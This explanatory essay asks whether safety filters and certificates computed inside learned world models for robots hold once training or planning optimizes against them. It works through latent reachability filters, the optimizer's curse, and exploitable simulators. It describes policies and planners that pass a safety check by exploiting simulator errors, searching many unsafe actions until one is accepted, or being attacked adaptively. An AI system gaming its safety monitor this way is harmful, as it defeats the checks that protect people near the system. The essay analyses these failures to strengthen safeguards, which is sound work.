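# Do safety certificates computed inside learned simulators survive optimization pressure?

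## What does a safety certificate from a learned simulator claim?

A safety certificate is a computed claim that a policy, a plan or a single action keeps a system out of a defined set of failures, together with the assumptions behind that claim. Control engineers have long computed such certificates from equations of motion. For many tasks nobody can write those equations down, so researchers have begun to compute certificates inside a world model, or learned simulator, which is trained on data to predict what state follows from a state and an action.

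Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, did this for a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets. Any sweet on the table counts as a failure. No usable formula describes how a soft bag folds and when its contents slide out, so they recorded 1,300 trajectories of camera images and arm motions: 1,000 with random motions, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without spilling and 150 in which it picked the bag up and spilled. They trained a world model on these recordings and labeled by hand the images that showed a spill. Inside the model, a learning algorithm worked through imagined futures and estimated, for each situation, whether any course of action would still avoid a spill and which motion gave the best chance of avoiding one. On the real arm, the result serves as a safety filter, a runtime check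 on proposed actions. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts where the proposed motion leads. If the prediction scores too low, control passes to a fallback policy that was also trained in the imagined futures.

The filter stops motions that spill sweets in the model. Whether it also stops motions that spill real sweets depends on how accurate the model is for the motions that a person or an algorithm proposes, which are not a random sample. Nakamura and colleagues say that the robot can only be guaranteed to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The question is whether that guarantee still holds in the real world once a person or an algorithm searches for behaviour that satisfies it.

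### Basic terms

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the arm's position, its grip and where the sweets lie in the bag. An action is what the controller does in one time step, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward is a number that scores how well a step serves the task, and a cost is a number that scores how much harm the step does. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward.

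A world model rarely has access to the true state. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a world model as one that turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state. It then uses that state and a candidate action to predict a probability distribution over the next internal state, observation, reward and cost. An internal state that is a compressed description of the scene is called a latent state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps under a policy or a fixed list of actions.

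The arm's model was trained on offline data, a fixed dataset recorded beforehand. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such a dataset without further interaction with the real system. Situations unlike the data are out of distribution, and the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness, such as the way loose sweets tumble, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Researchers often estimate it by training several models separately (an ensemble) and measuring how far their predictions spread, which is called ensemble disagreement.

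Conformal prediction is a method for setting an error threshold from held-out data. A designer who has n held-out cases and tolerates an error rate α computes an error score for each case, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 cases and a tolerated rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new case then exceeds it with a probability of at most 10 percent, whatever model produced the predictions. This guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new one is equally probable. The 10 percent is an average over possible draws of the held-out data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters (2025)* gives the distribution of coverage, the probability that a new case stays within the threshold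 set by a particular draw. For 99 cases, the standard deviation is about three percentage points around 90 percent coverage.

### Four kinds of certificate

Control theorists often reserve the word certificate for a function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function h that assigns each state a number, such that no state with h ≥ 0 is a failure and, from every such state, some course of action keeps h ≥ 0 forever. The second condition is more demanding. A car at full speed one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but it cannot brake in time, so h must be negative there too.

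A safety value function meets both conditions by construction. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest failure, with a negative sign inside the failure set, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a. The value function V solves

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the closest the system will come to failure if it takes the best action at every step from state s onward. Where V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest set that anyone could certify as safe under those dynamics.

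A control barrier function h has to satisfy only an inequality: in every state of the safe set, some action must keep the next value of h from falling below a minimum that depends on its current value. For example, if h can lose at most half its value in each step, it can go from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 but never below zero. Many functions satisfy such an inequality, and most of them certify a smaller set than V does. Either kind of function certifies that, from any state in its set, a safe action exists at every future step. To make the system take that action, the designer has to add a filter and a fallback policy.

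A predictive safety filter plans ahead from the current state instead of relying on a map of the safe states. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a version for reinforcement learning that plans each time the learned policy proposes an action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the planning problem. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed one, respects all constraints for a fixed number of steps, and ends in a terminal set, a small region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If such a sequence can begin with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. The promise is that such a sequence exists from the current state and that another will exist after the next step.

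That second half depends on the terminal set. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simpler check inside a world model. It rolls the policy's next few actions forward and accepts them if the predicted probability of failure stays below a threshold throughout, with a fallback plan ready. Without a terminal set, the forecast covers only the steps in the rollout, and safety after that depends on the fallback plan.

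Reinforcement learning researchers often settle for a bound on expected cost. The designer sets a budget d and requires that the total cost of a run, averaged over runs, stay below it. *SafeDreamer (2023)*, for example, takes this average over rollouts in a world model. The bound doesn't limit the cost of any single run. A policy that incurs one unit of cost in every run has the same average as one that incurs a hundred units in every hundredth run. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models (2022)* notes that, with a careful choice of cost, the constraint can become a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states.

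Finally, a statistical error rate is a claim about how often the check itself is wrong. Kim and colleagues set their threshold by conformal prediction on 50 recorded trajectories that had ended in a spill, with a target error rate of 12 percent. If the assumptions hold, the check will wrongly accept about 12 in 100 of the motions that would cause a spill. This rate doesn't directly measure how many of the accepted motions cause a spill, which also depends on how often the policy proposes such motions.

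The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it holds on average over calibration sets and not with high confidence for the particular system that the designer has tuned. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction (2021)* considers a warning system that catches all of 30 dangerous situations. A system that misses exactly 5 percent would do the same about one time in five, so this record cannot establish with high confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. Conformal prediction can work with limited data because it guarantees only the average rate.

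### Safe in the simulator and safe in reality

The sentence "this motion will not spill the sweets" can carry three meanings, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

It may mean that the simulator predicts no failure will follow from the motion. In principle, computation alone can settle this, but the latent state is often too large for an exact solution, so a neural network approximates the value function and adds its own errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models (2026)* notes that a latent safety filter "is itself learned from data" and can accept an action that leads to failure. Even an exact solution would cover only the events that the model represents. If the training recordings never showed the bag tearing, the model's rollouts may never include a tear.

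A certificate may also claim that the motion is safe in reality if the simulator's error stays within a stated bound. Most serious theorems in the field take this form. The designer treats the model error as a disturbance of limited size and requires safety under the worst disturbance within that limit. The limit matters because minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail, as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions*.

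Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out what the condition looks like when the certificate lives on a latent state. They take a barrier that does not overstate safety at one reference state for each latent state, and they prove that true safety never falls below

−(Lγ/r + D).

In this expression, γ is the largest mismatch between the real and predicted motion of the latent state, L is how steeply the barrier changes, and r is the rate constant in the barrier inequality. The encoder, which compresses observations, can map several physical states to one latent state, and D is how far true safety can drop from the reference state to the others. Since the floor is negative, the designer has to tighten the barrier by that margin and check the inequality again before the result guarantees safety.

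The D term is easy to overlook because a designer can measure γ and may find a small value reassuring. Mootz and colleagues construct a two-coordinate system in which the encoder keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. The hidden coordinate grows exponentially from any starting value above zero and never influences the visible one. The latent model is exact, so γ is zero. Two runs, one with the hidden coordinate starting at zero and one with it starting slightly above, produce identical latent states and actions forever, even though the second run becomes arbitrarily unsafe. A monitor that reads only the latent state and the actions therefore cannot tell the runs apart.

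The third meaning, which a bystander would assume, is that the motion is safe in reality, without conditions. To get there from the conditional statement, someone has to show that the error bound is true, and recorded data alone cannot do this. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If a plan passes through a situation with no data nearby, two possible real systems can agree on every recorded observation and differ only in that gap, one pushed upwards and the other downwards by an equal amount, which the data do not limit. A certifier that must be right about both systems has to decline or return a range of outcomes too wide to be useful. Any informative certificate therefore needs someone to supply a limit on how fast the error can change between data points. Observations can refute such a limit but cannot establish it away from where somebody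 measured.

Rare events cause a related difficulty. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that a policy will eventually reach a goal. It shows that samples cannot yield such a certificate at a fixed level of confidence unless the designer knows a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. In the paper's simplest case, if the one transition that leads to the goal occurs once in a thousand tries, the learner needs about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of a correct certificate, and the number grows without limit as the transition becomes rarer. The same arithmetic applies to a rare transition into failure, which the samples may miss. If the lower limit is known, a certificate computed on a sufficiently accurate learned model also holds for the real system.

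The knowledge to fill these gaps must come from physics, engineering limits or further testing. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds often remain outside the world model. For example, a vehicle validated in clear weather needs a way to check that the weather is still clear enough, which accurate traffic prediction does not provide.

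Three of the four kinds of certificate (value functions, predictive filters and cost bounds) start out as claims about the simulator when a designer computes them in a world model. The fourth, a conformal error rate, can be a claim about reality from the start if the calibration outcomes are real, but it holds only on average and only for cases like those in the calibration set.

### Where optimization pressure enters

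Optimization pressure is any search, by training or planning, that selects behaviour for how well it scores in the simulator or against the certificate. Such a search can lead to model exploitation, where it selects behaviour that scores well because the simulator is wrong. The pressure can enter a system in four places, possibly all at once.

The most familiar form of optimization pressure is training the task policy. If the policy learns from rollouts in the world model, training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward there, including behaviour that would earn nothing in reality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that such a policy can retain the model's biases after deployment, even if it never uses the model again. Choosing the finished policy with the best simulated safety record from among many applies a milder form of the same pressure.

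Computing the certificate also involves optimization. The equation for V contains a maximum over actions, so it selects the action with the best predicted escape in every state. If the model wrongly predicts that one odd motion rescues the bag, V rises in that state, then in the states that lead to it, and the fallback policy learns the odd motion as its emergency response. This can happen even when the task policy comes from elsewhere, such as a human operator with a joystick.

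At runtime, barrier filters and predictive filters search for the nearest action that passes the check. An upstream planner may also try many candidates until one passes. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe actions and its errors are independent. A planner that submits 50 unsafe actions then has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, even though the error rate per action is still 5 percent. A filter can also undermine its own calibration, because its interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery actions (*When World Models Lie*, 2026).

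The last source is deliberate attack, in which a person manipulates the training data, the observations or another input so that the model treats a dangerous action as safe. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, an attacker may know how the filter works and can adjust after each failed attempt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore do not accept robustness to random corruption as evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary.

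## How is a safety filter built inside a learned simulator?

Almost every step in the filter that Nakamura and colleagues built for the bag of sweets relies on the simulator, and an error at any of these steps can let a dangerous motion through.

### From camera images to a safety score

The encoder turns the camera images and the arm's position readings into the latent state z, and a second network, the latent dynamics, predicts the next latent state. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the encoder also receives the previous prediction, so z can include information that a single image lacks, such as how fast something is moving.

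The filter cannot distinguish scenes that the encoder maps to the same z, so it may have to refuse safe transitions in order to block unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* quantifies this effect. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and counts the share of safe transitions that fall into a cell with at least one unsafe transition. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of the safe transitions in the data to block every unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, the share was lowest when the filter had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. It was higher when the filter shared the planner's latent state, even if the safety labels had also shaped that state.

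The next part is the margin function l(z), which scores a latent state as safe or failed. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For the bag, people can judge whether an image shows a spill much more easily than they can judge how close it is to one, so Nakamura and colleagues trained the margin function as a classifier on the hand-labeled images. Training pushes l(z) above zero for safe images and below zero for spills, but its size is a poor measure of how near a spill is.

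In the imagined futures, which nobody labels, the classifier scores latent states that the dynamics model has predicted, including some that no camera image ever produced. A predicted spill counts as a failure only if its latent state resembles that of a real spill. If the model predicts a blurred or half-finished spill, the classifier may score it as safe.

### Why the equation takes a minimum over time

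The value function V now has to extend the margin from the present moment to the whole future. Nakamura and colleagues use the discounted safety Bellman equation,

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

Here z′ is the latent state the model predicts after action a, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, this is the safety value equation from the previous section, with the classifier in place of a true distance to failure.

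Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a plan that fails at one step can still score higher than a plan that never fails. Suppose one plan has margins of 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1 over five steps, and another has a margin of 0.5 throughout. The first plan has the larger sum, 3 against 2.5, even though it fails at the third step. The second plan has the larger minimum, 0.5 against −1, and no later success can raise the first plan's minimum.

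The discount ensures that the equation has only one solution. If the arm can hold still forever in a state with a margin of 1, the undiscounted equation for that choice is V = min{1, V}. Every number up to 1 solves it, so a learning algorithm could settle on any of them. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = 0.1 + 0.9 min{1, V}, and only V = 1 solves it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the discounted update is a contraction, meaning that each round of updates shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions, so repeated updates converge on a single answer. That made standard reinforcement learning usable for safety analysis, and they tried it on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

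Nobody can update every state in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues train two networks. A critic estimates the value of each action in each latent state, and an actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value. The trained actor is the fallback policy. Both networks learn from the model's imagined transitions, so the maximum in the equation is taken over predicted outcomes.

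### Three backups by hand

A backup applies the equation once to update a state's value from the values of its successors. Take four states of the bag. In Flat, the bag lies on the table, and the arm can leave it there or lift it by the closed end. Lifting leads to Lifted, then to Sliding, where the sweets move towards the opening, and then to Spilled. Assume that no action can stop the sweets after the lift. The classifier gives the first three states a margin of 1, because no sweet is on the table yet, and gives Spilled a margin of −1. Let γ be 0.9.

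Spilled leads only to itself, so its value is −1. The other backups run backwards from there:

V(Sliding) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −1} = −0.8

V(Lifted) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −0.8} = −0.62

V(Flat) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1} = 1

The last line uses the option of leaving the bag alone. The lifted state has a negative value even though an image of it looks harmless, because the value function accounts for what can happen next, which the classifier does not.

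Now suppose the world model contains one false transition. It predicts that a quick twist in Sliding returns every sweet to the bottom of the bag and the bag to the table. The maximum over actions selects the twist, and the backups become

V(Sliding) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1} = 1

V(Lifted) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1} = 1

| State | Margin l | Value with the correct model | Value with the false transition |
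|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifted | 1 | −0.62 | 1 |
| Sliding | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Spilled | −1 | −1 | −1 |

One wrong prediction has turned two negative values positive, and it would do the same to any longer run of states that leads to Sliding. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that one-step backups move safety information back only one step per update and can carry approximation errors with it. Wrongly predicting a spill after a good action does less harm, because the maximum comes from another good action if one remains.

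The false transition has to start from a state that is doomed but not yet labeled as a failure. If the model instead predicted a jump from Spilled back to Flat, V(Spilled) would stay at −1, because the minimum keeps the value of any state at or below its own margin. A jump out of a failure does damage only when the classifier misses the failure. Seo and colleagues show how that can happen with a simulated car whose training data never included entering one of two forbidden regions. When the car drives into that region in imagination, the model moves it straight to a safe place outside. (Their own filter treats such uncertain predictions as failures.)

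Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe even when the model is perfect. In the example, a state n steps before an unavoidable spill has a value of 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which turns positive at n = 7. At the arm's 15 decisions per second, that gives less than half a second of warning. With γ = 0.99, the sign changes only at n = 69, or 4.6 seconds. The discounted solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1, so Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 while training their discounted baseline.

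### The switching rule at runtime

At runtime, the arm carries out the proposed action if V(z′) exceeds a threshold δ, and the fallback policy's action otherwise. Nakamura and colleagues set δ to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the arm, which leaves some room for errors in V. In the four-state example, a threshold of 0.3 would also extend the warning from fewer than seven steps to fewer than ten.

With the correct model, the filter blocks lifting the bag because V(Lifted) is −0.62. With the false transition, it allows the lift at any threshold below 1, because Lifted now has the same value as a state that really is safe. Raising δ protects against small errors in V, but here any δ high enough to block the lift would also block leaving the bag flat.

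The filter also relies on the simulator for its one-step prediction. If z′ is wrong, the filter looks up the value of a situation that will not occur, even if the value function is correct. *When World Models Lie* demonstrates this with a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car covers more ground per step than the model predicts, so the plain latent filter reacts too late and the car hits an obstacle.

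### What the 2025 experiments measured

The often-quoted F1 score of 0.984 comes from a simulated car that had to avoid one fixed obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues chose this task because it has only three state variables, so a conventional solver can compute the true safe set on a grid. They could then check whether the latent filter classified each state correctly as safe or unsafe.

F1 combines two rates, the share of states rated safe that are actually safe and the share of actually safe states that the filter rates safe. A score of 0.984 corresponds to about three misclassified states for every 100 safe states the filter identifies correctly. F1 counts both kinds of error equally, but for a safety filter, rating a dangerous state safe is much worse than rating a safe state dangerous. Still, the result shows that reachability analysis on camera images can come close to the exact answer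 when the task is small and the data cover it well.

There was no exact answer to compare with on the real arm, so Nakamura and colleagues counted spills. They ran a deliberately weak imitation policy, one that copies human demonstrations, with and without the filter. The filter reduced spills by 63.6 percent, from 11 in 15 runs to 4 in 15. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few runs, the true spill rate under the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 55 percent. After training with Skittles, the filter failed with bags of M&M's.

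No policy in these experiments learned against the filter. The imitation policy was fixed and proposed the same motions whether or not the filter would accept them. The only optimization pressure came from training the fallback policy in imagination, and a count of spills can't separate its effect from ordinary model error. The 63.6 percent was therefore measured on a policy that ignored the filter, and it can't be used to predict the result for a policy rewarded for getting its actions accepted.

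Ordinary model error can make the filter act too late. *When World Models Lie* also applies the plain filter to a simulated arm that must place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one illustrated run, with no deliberate change to the conditions, the filter stepped in only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The paper also tests the filter on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When conditions matched the training data, the filter rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed, but it could prevent few failures once the experimenters jerked the tomato out of the pan. The paper therefore proposes a filter that adapts to observed prediction errors.

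### A filter that corrects instead of taking over

The switching rule either passes an action unchanged or hands control to a policy that doesn't account for the task, so the arm often stalls. A control barrier filter would instead make the smallest correction that keeps the arm safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains why the original value function is a poor basis for such corrections and makes two changes to how that function is trained.

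First, they add a penalty that keeps the slope of the margin l moderate between safe and failed latent states, which requires no additional labels. Without it, a classifier's score jumps at the edge of failure and is nearly flat everywhere else, so V can rate a cautious lift and a reckless one almost equally until the last moment. On the simulated car, the penalty reduced the largest single-step jump in l from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. They also prove that the steepness of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of l, provided that small differences between states do not grow too fast under the dynamics. That condition is restrictive for something like a sliding heap of sweets.

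The second change is to the critic's training data, half of which now comes from imagined runs of the task policy. In the original method, the critic learned almost entirely from the fallback policy's cautious actions, but at runtime it had to evaluate the actions of a policy trying to complete a task. Without this change, an otherwise identical filter produced erratic motions and spilled the sweets in 20 percent of trials.

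The main test on the arm used 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The unfiltered policy spilled in 62 percent of trials and completed the task safely in 38 percent. The switching filter eliminated the spills but left the success rate at 38 percent, because the arm stalled in all the other trials. The new filter also prevented all spills and raised the success rate to 80 percent. With no spills in 60 trials, a true spill rate above about 5 percent is unlikely for this policy and these starting positions.

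With this improvement, the filter no longer predicts z′ at runtime, because rolling the large world model forward for 50 candidate actions already exhausted the computer's memory. Instead, the critic scores up to 7,600 candidate actions directly, in about 10 milliseconds, and the filter picks the acceptable one closest to the action the task policy proposed. This removes the runtime prediction error, but the filter now depends entirely on a critic trained in imagination, and it searches thousands of actions for one the critic accepts. The method also assumes that the task policy stays fixed while the critic trains. If the policy keeps learning afterwards, it can move to actions on which the critic has little training. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee, because the latent states, dynamics and value function are all learned approximations.

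### Budgets on imagined cost

The other common route trains the task policy itself to be safe in imagination. *SafeDreamer* does this in one of its variants with imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The world model predicts a reward and a cost at each step, and learned value functions estimate what follows after the last one. Training balances expected reward against the cost budget d by maximizing

reward − λ (cost − d),

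where λ works as a price on cost. The price rises while the predicted cost exceeds the budget and falls once the cost is below it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that methods of this type kept to their cost limits more consistently than a well-known alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, on the Safety Gym benchmark.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to larger robot policies. It trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot motions, on rollouts from an interactive world model. Within each group of rollouts, it compares rewards and safety costs separately before applying the penalty weight to the costs. Subtracting cost from reward first can let a rollout with a very high reward score higher than the others even though it exceeds the cost limit.

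A budget limits only the average cost of the policy that training produced, whereas a safety value function covers any action a task policy might propose in a given state. A budget also permits some failures by design. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, note that permitting failures allows exploration during training but limits how safe the final policy can be. Their method compares each plan with the current safe policy and carries it out only if its estimated reward is at least as high and its estimated cost is no higher. Both estimates come from learned networks, so an unsafe plan can pass the comparison if its cost is underestimated.

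The false twist from the four-state example would also let a policy exceed a cost budget undetected. Suppose the budget is 0.05, each spill has a cost of 1, and a policy lifts the bag in 20 percent of runs, following each lift with the twist. The true expected cost is 0.2, four times the budget, but the model predicts no spills and therefore a cost of zero. Raising the penalty weight would not help, because it multiplies the predicted cost, which is zero.

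Unlike the arm's filter, SafeDreamer can correct its model's errors, because its agent keeps interacting with the environment and its world model keeps training on the results. If the policy tries a false rescue in the environment, the failure enters the data and the model can learn from it. After two million training steps on five camera-based tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, SafeDreamer had 94.3 percent lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns from imagined rollouts, at a similar reward. These costs were measured in the benchmark environment, not in the learned model. The agent has to make some of its mistakes in the environment for this correction to work, which is acceptable in a benchmark but may not be on a road or in a hospital. A policy trained offline gets no such correction, so the model's errors remain while the optimizer searches.

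## Why would optimization find the simulator's errors?

A search can find the simulator's errors just by comparing many options and keeping the one with the best prediction.

### The safest-looking of many plans

Suppose every available plan has a true failure risk of 5 percent. The simulator's estimate for each plan contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of 10 estimates averages about 3.5 percent, and the lowest of 1,000 averages about 1.8 percent. Because all the plans are equally risky, the larger search produces a lower estimate only by finding a larger error.

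A fixed limit has the same weakness. If the designer accepts any plan with an estimated risk below 2 percent, about one random plan in 740 passes, because its error has to be at least three standard deviations in the favourable direction. The chance that at least one plan passes is just over 1 percent among 10 plans and about 74 percent among 1,000.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal errors nor independence. Applied to risks, it compares the chosen plan c, which has the lowest estimate, with the plan s that is truly safest. The true risk of c is at least that of s, and the estimate for c is at most that for s. Therefore

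(true risk of c − estimate for c) ≥ (true risk of s − estimate for s).

The right-hand side is zero on average, because the estimates are unbiased and s doesn't depend on them. The left-hand side, which is how much the estimate understates the risk of the option the search chose, is therefore zero or more on average.

The understatement is smaller when the plans' errors are correlated. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of 1,000 estimates averages 3.4 percent instead of 1.8, and the chance that at least one plan meets the 2 percent limit falls from 74 percent to about 6. With perfect correlation, that chance falls to 1 in 740, but if one plan meets the limit, they all do. Estimates from one simulator usually share some of their error, so a thousand slight variations on one arm motion give a search far fewer chances to find an estimate that is much too low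 than a thousand unrelated motions would.

Differences in true risk also help, because a clearly better plan often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of one standard deviation the excess is 0.54, and with a spacing of three it is 0.07. (Their original paper had put the middle figure at only 0.22.)

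The example so far assumes that the simulator is equally accurate for every plan. In practice it tends to be less accurate where data are scarce, which makes the problem worse. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) describes a choice among 20 options, ten with fairly accurate estimates and ten with very noisy ones. The best option is probably one of the accurately estimated ones, but a noisy one is much more likely to have the highest estimate. The same happens with the 1,000 plans if 100 of them lie outside the data and have errors with a standard deviation of two points instead of one. On average, about seven of those 100 plans pass the 2 percent limit, against about one of the other 900. The 100 plans account for 85 percent of the false passes, so the search drifts out of distribution even though its objective doesn't reward unfamiliar behaviour.

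Removing the simulator's average bias would not stop optimization from finding its errors. In a study of 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, with a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attributed only about 24 percent of the overrun to systematically low estimates and the rest to selection. Running more rollouts doesn't solve the problem either, because it averages out the randomness within the simulator but leaves errors in the simulator's transitions unchanged.

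Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the typical value for options of that kind. If true risks vary around 5 percent with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the estimates have errors of the same size, an estimate of 2 percent should become 3.5 percent. Choosing by the adjusted numbers removes the optimizer's curse if the assumed distributions are correct. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from. For a simulator trained on fixed data, we don't know how large the errors are away from that data.

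### When the simulator reverses a ranking

The optimizer's curse treats errors as random draws, but a trained simulator is a fixed function with fixed errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, study whether such a simulator can at least be relied on to rank policies correctly. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, with later rewards discounted. They call the simulator exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

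J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π).

In other words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the simulator. This is a weaker condition than model exploitation, which also requires an optimizer to select π′ because of the error.

The main argument is geometric. A policy that chooses among a finite number of actions in a finite number of states is a list of probabilities, so changing it slightly means moving a short distance in the space of such lists. The gradient of the policy's value J is the direction in which J rises fastest. Unless the gradients for the simulator and for reality point in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which the simulated value rises and the real one falls. Small steps forwards and backwards along it give two policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order.

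If the gradients of the simulated and real values differ even slightly in direction, some policy changes will raise the simulated value while lowering the real one. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. Increasing the first by 0.001 raises the simulated value by 0.001 and the real value by 0.0009. Increasing the second by 0.001 leaves the simulated value unchanged and raises the real value by 0.0001. Increasing the first by 0.001 while decreasing the second by 0.010 therefore raises the simulated value by 0.001 but lowers the real value by 0.0001.

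The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout some small region. Bhamidipaty and colleagues rule this out for any simulator that ranks policies differently from reality. In a finite decision process, J is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. If the gradients point the same way throughout one region, they do so for all policies, and the two rankings are identical.

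The theorem applies when a simulator's ranking of policies differs from the real one and neither ranking ties all policies. Every set of policies that contains an open subset then also contains a reversed pair, meaning two policies that the rankings put in opposite orders. An open subset is one that includes, along with each of its policies, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

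The theorem implies that reversed pairs exist among good policies as well as poor ones that no training run would produce, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best one contain an open subset. Reversed pairs also exist among policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, for the same reason. But if two policies are both within 0.1 of the best real value, their real values differ by at most 0.1, so choosing the worse one loses at most that much. This limit doesn't apply to policies that are near-optimal only in the simulator.

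Restricting the optimizer to a finite list of policies doesn't solve the problem in general either. In reward hacking, the optimizer exploits a flawed reward instead of a flawed simulator. An earlier theorem guarantees that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies has some imperfect reward that never reverses a ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions give no such guarantee for simulators. Their counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, one in a single state and one in neither. Every simulator ranks these three correctly, so no simulator is both wrong about the ranking and harmless.

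Finite lists are not always exploitable, since in this counterexample no simulator can reverse the order of any two policies. But we have no general condition that a designer could use to identify safe lists in advance. If no simulated value is wrong by more than B, a particular list is safe when the simulated values of its policies all differ by more than 2B, because the policies must then be in the right order. To use this test, the designer has to know B.

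The theorem also applies only to expected discounted reward in processes with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover the continuous latent states of the robot arm's simulator or a value function based on a minimum over time. Even in finite processes, it doesn't directly apply to a neural network with fewer weights than there are independent action probabilities, because such a network can't produce an open set of policies.

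A certificate also needs more than a correct ranking of policies. Suppose three policies have real failure risks of 2, 4 and 6 percent, and the simulator predicts 1, 2 and 3 percent. The simulator ranks them correctly and is unexploitable on this list, but a limit of 2.5 percent would still admit the policy with a real risk of 4 percent. Conversely, ranking two policies in the wrong order doesn't harm a certificate if both are well below the limit.

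### A reversed pair is not yet a discovered one

The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that a particular optimizer will move from the better policy to the worse one. The example with two probabilities has a harmful direction, but an optimizer that follows the simulated gradient increases only the first probability, and the real value rises at 90 percent of the simulated rate. Following the simulated gradient lowers the real value only where the simulated and real gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

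Experiments confirm that the type of search matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on PointMaze, a navigation task in a physics engine that served as reality. Both planners used the same kind of learned world model to search for actions that would bring the final state close to a goal. One used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the whole action sequence to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. The other used the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them.

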